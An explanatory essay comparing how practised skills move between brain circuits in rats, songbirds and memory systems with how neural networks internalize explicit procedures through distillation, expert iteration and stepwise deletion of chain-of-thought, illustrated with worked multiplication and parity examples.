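The result also depends on the kind of movement. *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production of learned motor sequences* (Kawai, 2014), an earlier doctoral thesis, found that rats trained to move a joystick precisely did get worse after losing the motor cortex. Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette that many mammals, including humans, need the motor cortex for fine, dexterous movements. So we shouldn't assume that practised handwriting or typing could survive the same damage.

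Briefly silencing the motor cortex can have a very different effect from removing it. Neuroscience News' *Sensorimotor Cortex Commands the Performance of Skilled Movement* describes mice that stopped abruptly in the middle of a trained task when researchers silenced the motor cortex, and resumed as soon as its activity returned. Sudden silencing disrupts even the lever task that rats can do after permanent damage. This is likely because the deeper circuits normally receive steady signals from the cortex and need time to adjust when those signals stop. If so, briefly silencing an area can make it look more necessary than it is.

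### How control could move

Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, looked for the route by which the motor cortex teaches another part of the brain. They focused on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from both the cortex and the thalamus. The thalamus passes on information largely from other deep areas. In rats given the same lever task, they silenced about half of the motor cortex cells that connect to the striatum. Untrained rats with these cells silenced had not reached the required standard after 30,000 trials, whereas control rats reached it after about 18,600 on average. Silencing the cells made no difference in rats that already had the skill. But when they silenced the thalamus cells that connect to the striatum, trained rats lost their routines, went back to pressing the lever as untrained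 rats do, and could not relearn the task.

This narrows down the route by which the motor cortex might teach the deeper circuits but does not settle it, because the silenced cortex cells also branch to other parts of the brain. Wolff and colleagues concluded only that the motor cortex guides or otherwise enables changes in the deeper circuits.

Murray and Escola (2020), in *Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning*, built a mathematical model of how the thalamus could take over. Each cell in the model striatum adds up its weighted inputs from the cortex and the thalamus, and is active if the total is above zero. The cortical weights change only when the cell gives the wrong output, or barely gives the right one, and they change by enough to correct it. The thalamic weights change through Hebbian learning, which strengthens the link between an input and whatever output accompanies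 it, right or wrong. Hebbian learning has to be slow, or it would strengthen mistakes before the cortical weights had corrected them.

Suppose a cell should be active for a certain input, and after the first correction the cortex contributes 1 to its total and the thalamus 0. The cell now responds correctly, so the cortical weights stop changing, but every repetition adds a little to the thalamic contribution. When that contribution reaches 1, the thalamus supplies half the total, and at 3 it supplies three-quarters. The cell's output stays the same throughout. If we then remove the cortical contribution, the total falls to 3 and the cell is still active.

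In Murray and Escola's simulations, removing the cortical input increased errors on every pattern except the one the network had practised repeatedly. Removing the thalamic input disrupted the practised pattern, because later learning had overwritten the cortical weights for it. Both results agree with the experiments on rats. The model also explains why a handover can go unnoticed, since performance is already correct while control moves from the cortical input to the thalamic input. Murray and Escola cite evidence that mice and people come to depend less on the motor cortex as they practise a movement, which supports a handover more directly than the lesions do.

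The thalamic pathway learns from outputs that the cortical pathway has corrected, much as one artificial network can learn from another's answers in distillation. It gets no separate signal when an output stops being useful, so practised behaviour is hard to change. When the modellers trained a network by reward and then changed the rewarded output, a version with only the cortical pathway switched to the new output. The version with both pathways took longer, and after enough practice on the old output it did not switch. They suggested that habits form in this way. They also trained a network in which both pathways learned by reward, one fast and one slow. It learned the right outputs but lost them when the fast pathway was removed, because nothing in the training had pushed the slow pathway to produce them by itself.

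### Skills that stay in the cortex

Repetition is not always enough to move a skill out of the cortex. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press three levers in a set order. Six rats practised one order until it was automatic. After the researchers removed the motor cortex, five regained their old success rate within a few days, and their movements had hardly changed. The sixth had learned to reach the levers with an unusually contorted posture, which may have needed finer control.

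Another seven rats had to produce a different order in each block of six trials. Lights showed them which lever to press for the first three trials, and they had to remember the order for the other three. Without the motor cortex, their success rate fell to about one in twelve, the rate expected from guessing. It had not returned to normal after a month of further training. The rats could still press a single lever without difficulty, so they had lost the ability to put the presses in the right order.

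When rats practised an automatic sequence alongside the flexible task, it stayed dependent on the motor cortex, although the same kind of sequence became independent when rats practised it alone. Mizes and colleagues explained this with a simple network model in which a deeper circuit can take over a sequence if each movement reliably predicts the next. If the left lever sometimes comes before the centre lever and sometimes before the right, the circuit can't determine the next movement from the previous ones and needs information from the cortex.

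This may also explain a result in Kawai's thesis that otherwise seems to conflict with theirs. Some of her rats had learned the lever-pressing task with external cues and kept the skill without a motor cortex. But the timed sequence was the same every time, so the next movement was predictable even without the cue.

Longhand multiplication is more like the task with the lights. After the pupil writes the 8 of 48, what she writes next depends on the digits in the problem, not on the movement she just made. If the same principle applies to her, practice could make writing each digit automatic while the order of the digits still depended on more flexible circuits. Nobody has shown this for arithmetic, and rats depend less on the motor cortex for basic movements than people do.

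### A tutor in the songbird's brain

In the two-pathway model, the second pathway learns passively from what the first one makes happen. Songbirds seem to have a more active kind of teacher. A young male zebra finch learns his father's song by trying out sounds, and then keeps that song for life. One area of his brain, HVC, keeps time with cells that fire at precise moments in the song. It sends signals to a second area, RA, which controls the muscles for singing and breathing. RA also receives signals from a third area, LMAN, whose activity varies from one attempt to the next. LMAN makes the song more variable, so that the bird can discover better versions. Researchers used to think this was its only role, but later experiments found that it also pushes the song towards fewer errors, and that RA gradually takes over this correction.

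Teşileanu, Ölveczky and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Rules and mechanisms for efficient two-stage learning in neural circuits*, modelled the three areas as a conductor (HVC), a student (RA) and a tutor (LMAN). Learning changes the weights of the connections from conductor to student. For one such connection, the rule is

d*W*/d*t* = *η* × *c* × (*g* − *θ*)

where *W* is the weight, *c* measures the conductor cell's recent activity, *g* is the tutor's signal to the student cell, *θ* is a fixed threshold and *η* sets the speed of learning. In words, a recently active connection grows stronger while the tutor's signal is above the threshold and weaker while it is below. For example, let *η* be 0.01, *c* be 2 and *θ* be 10. A tutor signal of 13 raises the weight at a rate of 0.01 × 2 × 3 = 0.06, and a signal of 8 lowers it at a rate of 0.04. The student cell's own activity does not appear in the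 rule.

The best tutor signal is the threshold minus a multiple of the student's recent average error. If a muscle has been pulling too hard, the error is positive, the signal drops below the threshold and the connections responsible get weaker. How far back the tutor should average depends on how the student learns. In the full rule, *c* is *α* times an average of the conductor's activity over roughly the last 80 milliseconds, minus *β* times an average over roughly the last 40, with *α* − *β* = 1. The best period for averaging the error is 80*α* − 40*β* milliseconds. That is 80 milliseconds for a student with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, and 440 for one with *α* = 10 and *β* = 9, in which the exact timing of the signals matters much more.

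Teşileanu and colleagues simulated mismatched tutors and students. If the tutor averaged over too long a period, the student learned slowly. If the period was too short, learning often broke down, and some students got worse with practice. Small mismatches did little harm. A good tutor therefore needs more than accurate information about errors, since the same correction can help one student and mislead another. The model predicts that the tutor and student areas in real finches are well matched, but experiments would have to check this.

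The model also needs a source for the error. *Correctness is its own reward*, a modelling study from 2025, proposes that while a young finch listens to his father, his hearing areas learn to cancel out the song they expect. When he later sings, the remaining activity would mark where his song differs from his father's. One network of this kind agreed well with existing recordings from finches, and its error signals were good enough to train a simple artificial singer. This makes the tutor model more plausible, but the study did not test whether LMAN teaches RA in the way the equation describes.

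### When the student should not learn everything

Memory research also has a two-stage idea. In the traditional account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and then passes them on to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, until the hippocampus is no longer needed. But some memories seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why this lasting dependence might be useful.

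The model has a teacher, a student and a notebook. The teacher is the environment, which produces pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a ravine and the presence of water. The student is the neocortex, which learns to predict the output from the input. The notebook is the hippocampus, which records each example after a single exposure and later replays it. With each replay, the student adjusts its weights slightly to bring its prediction closer to the replayed output. The notebook recalls examples well but is poor at predicting new ones. The student can pick up a general relationship, though it learns slowly.

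When the environment is noisy, each output is partly due to chance, and the notebook records and replays the chance part along with the rest. For example, the output might really be twice the input, while the student's only example pairs an input of 1 with an output of 2.3. If the student fits this example perfectly, it learns to multiply by 2.3 and predicts 23 for an input of 10, where the right answer is 20. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the student has fitted the chance part of the example and so predicts new outputs less accurately.

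In the main simulations, Sun and colleagues gave the student 100 examples and 100 adjustable weights, enough to fit every example exactly, including the noise. With a noiseless teacher, more replay kept improving both memory and prediction. With a moderately noisy teacher, more replay kept improving the student's memory of the examples, but its predictions improved for a while and then got worse. When the noise was much stronger than the signal, any replay could make predictions worse. Sun and colleagues proposed that the brain stops the transfer from notebook to student when more of it would hurt prediction, so that the student keeps the general relationship while the details stay in the notebook.

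To find that point, the brain would need to estimate how predictable the environment is. For instance, it could hold back some of the stored examples and stop when the student's predictions for them began to get worse. The theory shows that this would work and accounts for memories that never leave the hippocampus, but the mechanism for stopping is still a hypothesis. A rat's lever sequence also had to be predictable to leave the cortex, but for a different reason. The deeper circuit could not learn an unpredictable sequence, whereas the neocortex in this model can learn the noise, but its predictions get worse when it does.

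Multiplication has no noise, because 12 × 34 is always 408, but a pupil's record of it may contain errors. If she once got 418 and never found out, she would learn the mistake by replaying that calculation.

### Teachers that cannot explain themselves

In both rats and finches, the brain's teacher, like its student, appears to be opaque, so the evidence does not support equating the teacher with explicit knowledge. Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette that he assumed his rats did not know they were doing a timing task. They had found by trial and error that a certain series of movements brought water. The motor cortex was essential to that learning, but nothing suggests that it held a readable instruction to wait 700 milliseconds. The finch's tutor area likewise sends a changing pattern of activity, and in the model it can build that pattern using only a signal of how well the last attempt went.

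Handovers also occur in learning that hardly anyone would call explicit. *Principles of operation of a cerebellar learning circuit* models how monkeys adjust the eye movements that follow a moving target. Over many trials, the memory passes from a process that learns and forgets quickly to one that does both slowly, and both processes may take place in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Memories that depend on the hippocampus are closer to explicit knowledge, because people can often describe the events they remember. But a pupil who remembers getting 408 for 12 × 34 on Tuesday can report the answer and may not remember the steps.

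In people, the fast process may still draw partly on knowledge they can put into words. *Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Affects Fast But Not Slow Adaptive Processes* describes how patients with poor memory for facts and events learned to reach for a target while a force pushed their arm off course. The researchers fitted a model with a fast and a slow process to the movements of patients and healthy people. The patients' fast process retained less from one trial to the next, while their slow process seemed normal. The patients compensated for the force only slightly less well than the healthy group, and the difference in the fast process doesn't prove that the healthy group was following a stated rule.

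## How is an explicit procedure trained into a network's weights?

Researchers can train an explicit procedure into a network's weights through retraining called internalization. They start with a network that solves problems by a slow procedure, such as writing out each line of a multiplication, and change its weights until it gives the same answers without that procedure. In animals, neuroscientists have to infer that one brain circuit has taken over from another, usually by damaging one and watching what the animal can still do.

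### What counts as internalization

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, gave a formal definition. Let *h*_θ be the function that a network computes in one run with weights θ, and let *P*(*h*_θ) be a slower procedure that uses the network, perhaps many times, before it returns an answer. When a language model does longhand, *h*_θ produces one token from the text so far, and *P*(*h*_θ) keeps calling it until the answer appears. A new set of weights, θ′, internalizes the procedure if two conditions hold for every input *x*:

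*h*_θ′(*x*) = *P*(*h*_θ)(*x*)

Time of *h*_θ′(*x*) < Time of *P*(*h*_θ)(*x*)

The network with the new weights gives the same answers as the slow procedure, but sooner. The slow procedure can query the network but cannot change its weights, because otherwise a training run would count as a slow procedure.

Both sets of weights must also belong to the same class of models. This separates internalization from distillation, which usually copies one model into a different one, often a smaller one. Tsilivis and colleagues compare internalization to the human case, where practice reconfigures a single brain. Distillation doesn't have to shorten the procedure. A small student could learn to write out 48 and 360 exactly as its large teacher does. Each step would then take less computation, but the procedure would be as long and as readable as before.

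Tsilivis and colleagues say informally that the retrained network carries out the same procedure in fewer steps. Their formal conditions concern only answers and time, so a network that computed 408 by an entirely different procedure would also meet them.

Since real networks rarely match another system on every input, the paper adds an approximate version. It requires the fast system's average error, on a chosen distribution of problems, to be within a small amount *ε* of the slow system's. Suppose a model gets 3 per cent of four-digit multiplications wrong when it writes out its steps and 4 per cent wrong when it answers directly. It passes with *ε* = 0.01, even if it never gets the same problem wrong both ways. So the approximate version guarantees a similar error rate, but not high fidelity (how often a copy gives the same output as the original).

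### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

To find the new weights, most methods borrow from distillation and use the outputs of the slow system, the teacher, as training targets for the fast one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the standard recipe in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their idea is that a teacher's probabilities hold more information than its top answer.

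A network first gives each possible output *k* a score *s*ₖ, known as a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

The number *T* is the temperature. Networks normally use *T* = 1, which tends to put nearly all the probability on one output. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across outputs. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that this helps because very peaked probabilities may give the student little information.

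Suppose a teacher assigns three answers to 12 × 34 the following logits: 6 for 408, 3 for 418 and 0 for 84. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 95.0, 4.7 and 0.2 per cent. At *T* = 3 the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. The teacher still ranks 408 first, but its probabilities now give the student a clearer signal that 418 is a better guess than 84.

The student's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, combines two terms:

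Loss = *λ* × *H*(correct answer, student at *T* = 1) + (1 − *λ*) × *T*² × *H*(teacher at *T*, student at *T*)

Here *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when *q* matches *p*, and *λ* sets how much the correct answer counts. The factor *T*² compensates for the temperature, which reduces the second term's effect on the weight updates by a factor of roughly *T*².

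Suppose the student's logits for the three answers are 3, 0 and 3, so it rates 408 and 84 as equally likely. At *T* = 3 its probabilities are 42.2, 15.5 and 42.2 per cent. Its cross-entropy with the teacher is 1.11, while a perfect match would give 0.83. Its cross-entropy with the correct answer is 0.72. With *λ* = 0.1, the whole loss is about 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 9 × 1.11, or 9.0. The teacher's term pushes 408 and 418 up and 84 down, whereas training on the correct answer alone would push both wrong answers down. The student therefore learns something about which mistakes are near misses, but it learns nothing about 48 or 360 from these three numbers.

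### Search that trains its own guide

In almost any board game position, a program can choose a move by playing out possible continuations and seeing which moves tend to win, though this is slow. A common version, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates thousands of games from the current position, tries moves more often if they have done well so far, and then plays the move it has tried most. Each simulated game is easy to follow, but reading all of them would be tedious. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that each search plans from a single position and that its results don't carry over to others.

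Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, combined search with a network that generalises. They called the method expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. The network plays against itself to produce positions, the search analyses them, and the network trains to reproduce the results. The improved network then guides the next round of search, which finds better moves for the network to learn.

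Consider one position with three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search runs 10,000 simulations and tries A 2,000 times, B 7,000 times and C 1,000 times. These counts, divided by 10,000, become the target π, and the network's loss is

−Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) = −(0.2 log 0.5 + 0.7 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2) = 1.14

This is the same cross-entropy as in distillation. Training lowers it towards 0.80, its value when the network gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. In the next round, the search adds a bonus of 100 × *p*(*a*)/(*n* + 1) to its rating of each move, where *n* is how often it has tried that move. Move B starts with a bonus of 70, so the search tries it early. After 99 tries the bonus has shrunk to 0.7, and the simulated results matter more. The search can therefore correct the network when the network's initial probabilities are wrong.

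Anthony and colleagues tested the parts of this loop on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They trained one network on the full counts and another on only the move that the search chose. The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well, but the one trained on the counts played better, by about 50 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The counts show when two moves are nearly equally good, so the network can be less accurate in those positions and more accurate in positions where the choice matters.

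After more training, partly on positions from its own games, the network, using no lookahead, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search used to train it. It had not become a copy of the search, though. An earlier version, trained on the first 100,000 positions, chose a different best move from the search in nearly half of the positions. When Anthony and colleagues used the strongest network to guide the search, the guided search beat the original in 97 per cent of games. Guidance made the search about half as fast, but when the original search ran twice as many simulations, it won only 56 per cent of games against the same search with the usual number.

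AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, used a similar loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started from random play and gave the program no human games to study. Its network produces move probabilities *p* and also a prediction *v* of who will win. The loss for a position is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

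where *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and the last term penalises large weights. If the network in the example above predicted *v* = 0.2 and the player won, the first term would be 0.8² = 0.64, and the loss would be 0.64 + 1.14 = 1.78 before the penalty. After about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program was better than any human player. Silver and colleagues report that it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion by 100 games to 0.

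In games, each round of training can improve the search that the network learns from, because the quality of a search depends on the time and guidance it gets. Longhand multiplication, by contrast, already gives the right answer every time, so a second round could improve only speed. AlphaGo Zero's search is also only partly transparent, because it relies on evaluations from the opaque network.

### Taking the written steps away

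For language models, the slow procedure is usually a chain of thought. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to move it from written text into the layers of the network. Smolensky co-wrote the paper 35 years after describing his two processors, and it draws on Anderson's idea of compiling explicit reasoning into something automatic.

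First, a teacher model learns to write out the steps, and a student model learns to produce the answer from a selection of the teacher's internal activations, one set from each layer. Next, a third network, the emulator, learns to predict those activations from the problem alone. Finally, the researchers connect the emulator to the student and train the pair to get the answer right. Tsilivis and colleagues count this method as an early internalization scheme, although it produces two coupled networks rather than the original model with new weights.

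The steps stopped being readable in the last stage of training. Deng and colleagues translated the emulator's predictions on school word problems back into words. Before this stage, the words looked much like the teacher's written steps, but the system solved only 9.4 per cent of the problems. Afterwards it solved 21.9 per cent, and the words no longer made sense. When the researchers kept the emulator fixed and trained only the student, accuracy reached 13.0 per cent, so much of the improvement depended on letting the system move away from its teacher's steps.

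A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that needs no separate teacher. They train a model on full chains of thought and then delete tokens from the start of the chain, retraining as they go. Each digit in their training strings is a separate token, and the digits of every number run backwards, because a model finds it easier to begin with the units. For 12 × 34, the strings at three of the seven stages are:

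- Stage 0: 21 × 43 = 84 + 063 = 804
- Stage 3: 21 × 43 = 063 = 804
- Stage 6: 21 × 43 = = 804

At stage 0 the model learns to write 48, 360 and 408. By stage 3 the 48 has disappeared, but 360 alone does not give the answer, so the model has to make up for the missing 48 in its activations. At stage 6 it goes straight from the problem to 408. At each stage, the loss is

−log *P*(remaining steps and answer | problem)

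so the model gets no penalty or reward for how it deals with a deleted step, only for what comes after.

Real training runs deleted tokens faster than this, at eight per pass through the data. A product of two nine-digit numbers has a chain of 246 tokens, which takes about 31 passes to remove. The process was fragile. In one test with seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell to zero partway through and then recovered, but it didn't recover fully when the researchers deleted 16 tokens per pass or when they deleted tokens from the end of the chain. They suspect that early steps are easier to absorb because the model can spread the work over all the positions of the problem, while late steps depend on everything before them. It helped to reset the training algorithm's running averages at each deletion and, about 2 per cent of the time, to remove one or more extra tokens, which gave the model some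 practice at the next stage. Even then, if two runs differed only in their random starting point, one could succeed and the other fail.

Deng and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 12 layers and 117 million weights. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. The speeds are for five-digit multiplication and are relative to a model that answers directly.

| Training method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | GSM8K | Speed |
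|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full written steps, kept in use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0.14 |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 13% | 1.00 |
| Emulator (2023) | 97% | 10% | not reported | 20% | 0.71 |
| Stepwise deletion (2024) | 100% | 95% | 99% | 30% | 1.00 |

The emulator did much better on five-digit problems with the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, reaching 96 per cent accuracy. With stepwise deletion, the small model solved nine-digit problems about 11 times faster than when it wrote out the steps.

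Memorised answers can't explain these scores. The training set had 808,000 problems, which is about 1 per cent of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and a far smaller fraction of the nine-digit pairs. Logan's account of stored answers might still apply to smaller pieces, such as products of single digits, but the network must combine them somehow.

The method had limited success on word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 51 per cent on GSM8K with stepwise deletion, compared with 38 per cent when it was trained on answers alone and 68 per cent when it wrote out its steps. Phi-3 gained almost nothing, scoring 31 per cent with stepwise deletion, compared with 28 per cent from answers alone and 74 per cent with written steps. In multiplication, GPT-2 Small could not learn to handle eleven-digit numbers with the whole chain deleted. With only part of the chain deleted, it got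 over 70 per cent right and ran four times as fast as with full written steps.

A network can also learn to multiply without written steps. Deng and colleagues cite Shen and others (2023), who taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by mixing easier and harder problems. That method was specific to arithmetic, whereas stepwise deletion can in principle start from any chain of thought.

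### Keeping only the answers that agree

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that, unlike stepwise deletion, doesn't require worked examples with correct answers. Psychologists often call fast, automatic thinking "System 1" and slow, deliberate thinking "System 2". The paper uses "System 2" for any method that makes a language model produce intermediate text before it answers.

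For example, a model might write out the multiplication 12 × 34 eight times and get 408 six times and 84 twice. The researchers would keep the majority answer, 408, discard the working, and train the model to give that answer directly. If there were no majority, they would drop the problem. For some tasks, they instead change the question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, and keep the problem only if the answer stays the same. Nobody has to supply the right answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. If the model left out the zero in most of its attempts, it would be trained to answer 84.

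Yu and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-70B-chat, a language model with openly available weights. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of two words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". It scored 30.0 per cent when it answered normally and 44.5 per cent when it first rephrased the question in a separate step. After training on the filtered answers from this two-step method, it scored 98.0 per cent without rephrasing, compared with 87.5 per cent after training on unfiltered answers.

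A student that beats its teacher by this much has learned something beyond the teacher's procedure. Voting over eight attempts makes the training answers better than a typical single attempt, and the model may also have gained from practice at the task itself. When Yu and colleagues trained it on filtered versions of its own direct answers, without the slow method, it improved to 69.5 per cent, a rise that accounts for more than half of the total gain. By the approximate definition above, the 98 per cent model would count as having internalized the rephrasing method only if *ε* were very large, because its error rate is so much lower than the teacher's.

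Retraining also worked on other tasks. When a question came with someone's misleading opinion, the original model was right 51.6 per cent of the time. Rewriting the question first to remove the opinion raised this to 76.0 per cent, and the retrained model scored 81.3 per cent without rewriting. In a test of tracking a coin through a series of flips, the retrained model scored 75.7 per cent, close to the slow method's 77.2 per cent. The largest reduction in tokens came in judging which of two answers to a question was better. In the slow method, the model listed criteria, scored the answers on each and averaged the scores, using over 2,000 tokens per comparison. Its choices matched those of human judges 49.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58.4 per cent for the retrained model, which used four tokens.

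Chain-of-thought mathematics was the exception. On GSM8K, the model got 52.8 per cent right when it reasoned step by step, but 7.1 per cent after training on the filtered answers. That is no better than the 7.6 per cent it got by answering directly when given eight examples.

The amount and quality of the training data seem to explain much of Yu and colleagues' failure. They had 7,461 training problems, and only 57 per cent of the filtered answers were right. Deng and colleagues, who had some success with the same problems by removing the steps gradually, had about 378,000 training problems. Mistral 7B reached 38 per cent by training on that larger set with no steps at all, and gradual deletion added 13 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also used different models.

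### Reasoning and prompts as teachers

The same approach works with a prompt in place of a chain of thought. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) called this context distillation. Suppose a model multiplies more reliably when its prompt includes the instruction "remember the zero when you multiply by the tens digit". Researchers collect the model's answers with the instruction, then train it to give the same answers without the instruction. The instruction becomes part of the weights, so the user no longer has to type it. Deng and colleagues regard each stage of their method as context distillation of a single token.

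Some methods from 2025 shorten the reasoning instead of removing it. CODI, by Shen and colleagues, has a model learn from its own written reasoning to replace the steps with internal states, which are lists of numbers. Skip-Thinking, by Chen and colleagues, divides the chain of reasoning into chunks when it trains a smaller model. A reader can still check some of the steps in a shorter text, but a sequence of internal states is as hard to read as any other activation.

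Tsilivis and colleagues trained models on chains of every length at once, instead of deleting steps on a schedule. Each training example has a randomly chosen number of steps and a hint indicating how long the answer should be. For 12 × 34, this would mean mixing all seven versions of the string, from the full six tokens of working to none. On artificial counting tasks, which require keeping a running total, one model learned both to answer directly and to write out its steps in full. This method also removes the need to choose a deletion schedule, which can affect whether training succeeds.

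Such a model can write out its steps or answer directly, which is faster, so users can ask for the steps when they want to check an answer. But its internal computation may differ between the two modes, so the written steps would not necessarily explain an answer it gave directly.

The slow system can also receive partial results as inputs instead of writing them out. In another experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues gave a simple network some partial results as extra inputs, then replaced them with zeros one by one until the network worked without them. Training on a random mixture of the stages again worked as well as training on them in strict order.

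### Why teach a network what people already know?

Multiplication is an odd thing to teach a neural network, because a calculator already does it perfectly by following explicit rules. Researchers use those same rules to generate 808,000 worked examples for training. The trained networks are slightly less accurate than a calculator and much harder to check.

In an essay for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati criticised researchers and companies for making systems learn tasks from examples when the rules are already well known. He argued that learning from examples makes sense for tasks such as recognising faces, because nobody can state how they do it. But he had heard of companies turning their standard procedures into "data" so that a system could learn them back, and he pointed to researchers who trained a network on billions of examples to solve Rubik's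 Cube, a puzzle with simple rules. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching. The employee might notice things that the manual leaves out, but would learn the job very inefficiently. A system that learns this way is also hard to advise or correct, because it may not share any concepts with its users.

He is clearly right about tasks that consist only of multiplying. The case for training is stronger when the explicit procedure covers only part of the task, because the network then contributes something its designers could not have written. A word problem in GSM8K needs arithmetic, but someone first has to work out which numbers to add or multiply, and there is no complete set of rules for that. In Go, the rules and the search procedure are easy to write down, but a player can't tell from either which moves are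 worth considering.

Another reason is that a method that takes over 2,000 tokens to compare two answers may be too slow to use, while one that takes four is fast enough. Finally, the steps can make a task learnable. GPT-2 Small learned almost nothing about five-digit multiplication from answers alone. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can learn one artificial task through steps that later disappear, although learning the task directly is computationally hard.

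These methods also partly answer Kambhampati's objection. Stepwise deletion gives the network the procedure line by line, whereas a network trained only on answers would have to discover one. Kambhampati himself allowed that explicit knowledge may serve as a starting point for learning to refine. But the network still receives the rule as examples. By the end of training, nobody can correct a step by editing it, so Deng and colleagues would have to retrain their network to fix a misplaced zero.

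## Which procedures can a network absorb, and what is lost?

Researchers have used parity, a simpler task than multiplication, to explain why steps can help a network even if they later disappear. The network sees a string of bits (zeros and ones) and has to determine whether a secret selection of them contains an odd number of ones. Anyone who knows the selection can go through it bit by bit, keeping a running parity that starts at 0 and flips whenever the next bit is a one. If the selected bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the running parity goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means "odd".

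A learner who sees only strings and answers has to work out which bits were selected. There are 5,200,300 ways to select 12 bits out of 25, and a guess that includes only 11 of the right 12 agrees with the right answer on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than chance. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the error, but here hardly any small adjustment affects the error.

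Written steps break up this search. The first partial parity is the first selected bit, so the learner only has to find which of the 25 bits that is. The second combines that result with one more bit, which leaves 24 candidates, and so on. Over 12 steps the learner considers at most 25 + 24 + … + 14 = 234 candidates.

Tsilivis and colleagues gave a simple network partial parities for a problem of this size, then took them away. They made 10 per cent of the training answers wrong. Without these errors, ordinary algebra would be enough to work out the selection, but nobody knows an efficient method for the version with errors. The network failed to learn the task from strings and answers alone, but learned it with the help of the partial parities.

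### Two proofs about parity

The artificial task that Tsilivis and colleagues' simplified transformer provably learns is also parity, but without errors in the answers. Their network computes its answer as

σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d)

where the *x*'s are the bits, the *w*'s are weights that start at zero, and σ gives 0 for an even total and 1 for an odd one. While all the partial parities are in the training text, the network learns to write the first one by giving the first selected bit a weight of −1. After the researchers delete that step, the network has to produce the second partial parity directly, and the second selected bit also gets a weight of −1. Each further deletion adds one more bit.

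Suppose the selection is bits 1, 3 and 4 of a five-bit string. The weights go from (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, −1, 0, 0), then to (−1, 0, −1, −1, 0). For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 the final total is −3, which is odd, so the answer is 1. The proof shows that, with high probability, the finished network is right on every possible string. Each stage needs a number of examples that grows roughly as the cube of the string's length.

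The finished network no longer keeps a running parity. It gets the same answers by adding up all the selected bits at once and checking whether the total is odd. It can do this because the researchers built in the odd-or-even function σ, so it only had to learn which bits to select. They also made attention depend on a bit's position, not its value, and rounded the weights to whole numbers after each stage, although their experiments worked without rounding.

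*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for networks with several layers. These networks combine the selected bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one is left. With 16 selected bits, the first round gives eight partial parities, and later rounds give four, two and one. Training starts with all 15 results in the text and then blanks out one round at a time, so it takes four stages instead of the 15 needed to remove one result at a time. In general, *k* selected bits need log₂ *k* stages and the same number of layers.

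In this network the hidden computation does mirror the written one, with one round in each layer. Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer network on strings of 30 bits with 16 selected. It reached 100 per cent accuracy, and each layer attended almost entirely to the pairs of results it had to combine. But they had designed the network around the tournament. They fixed which results each layer could read and which positions it could write to, built in the function that combines two bits, and kept a blank position for every hidden result. The network had to learn which bits to combine, but not that combining them in pairs would help. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that applying their method to a language model would first require a way to divide its reasoning into rounds.

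### Counters that go round in a circle

Ordinary transformers have no built-in odd-or-even function and no tournament, so Tsilivis and colleagues also tested them. They used semiautomata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read each input. Most were counters modulo *n*, which have *n* states and go back to 0 after *n* − 1, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 10, the inputs 7, 8 and 6 take the counter from 0 to 7, then to 5 and then to 1. A pupil who adds a column in longhand and keeps only the last digit does the same thing.

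The transformers had to give the final state after 15, 20 or 25 inputs. Some trained on the final state alone and some on text that listed every intermediate state. The rest trained by stepwise deletion from the beginning of the chain. The researchers repeated each set-up from 30 random starting points and counted a run as successful if the network got more than 95 per cent of new sequences right. There were far too many possible sequences for a network to memorise.

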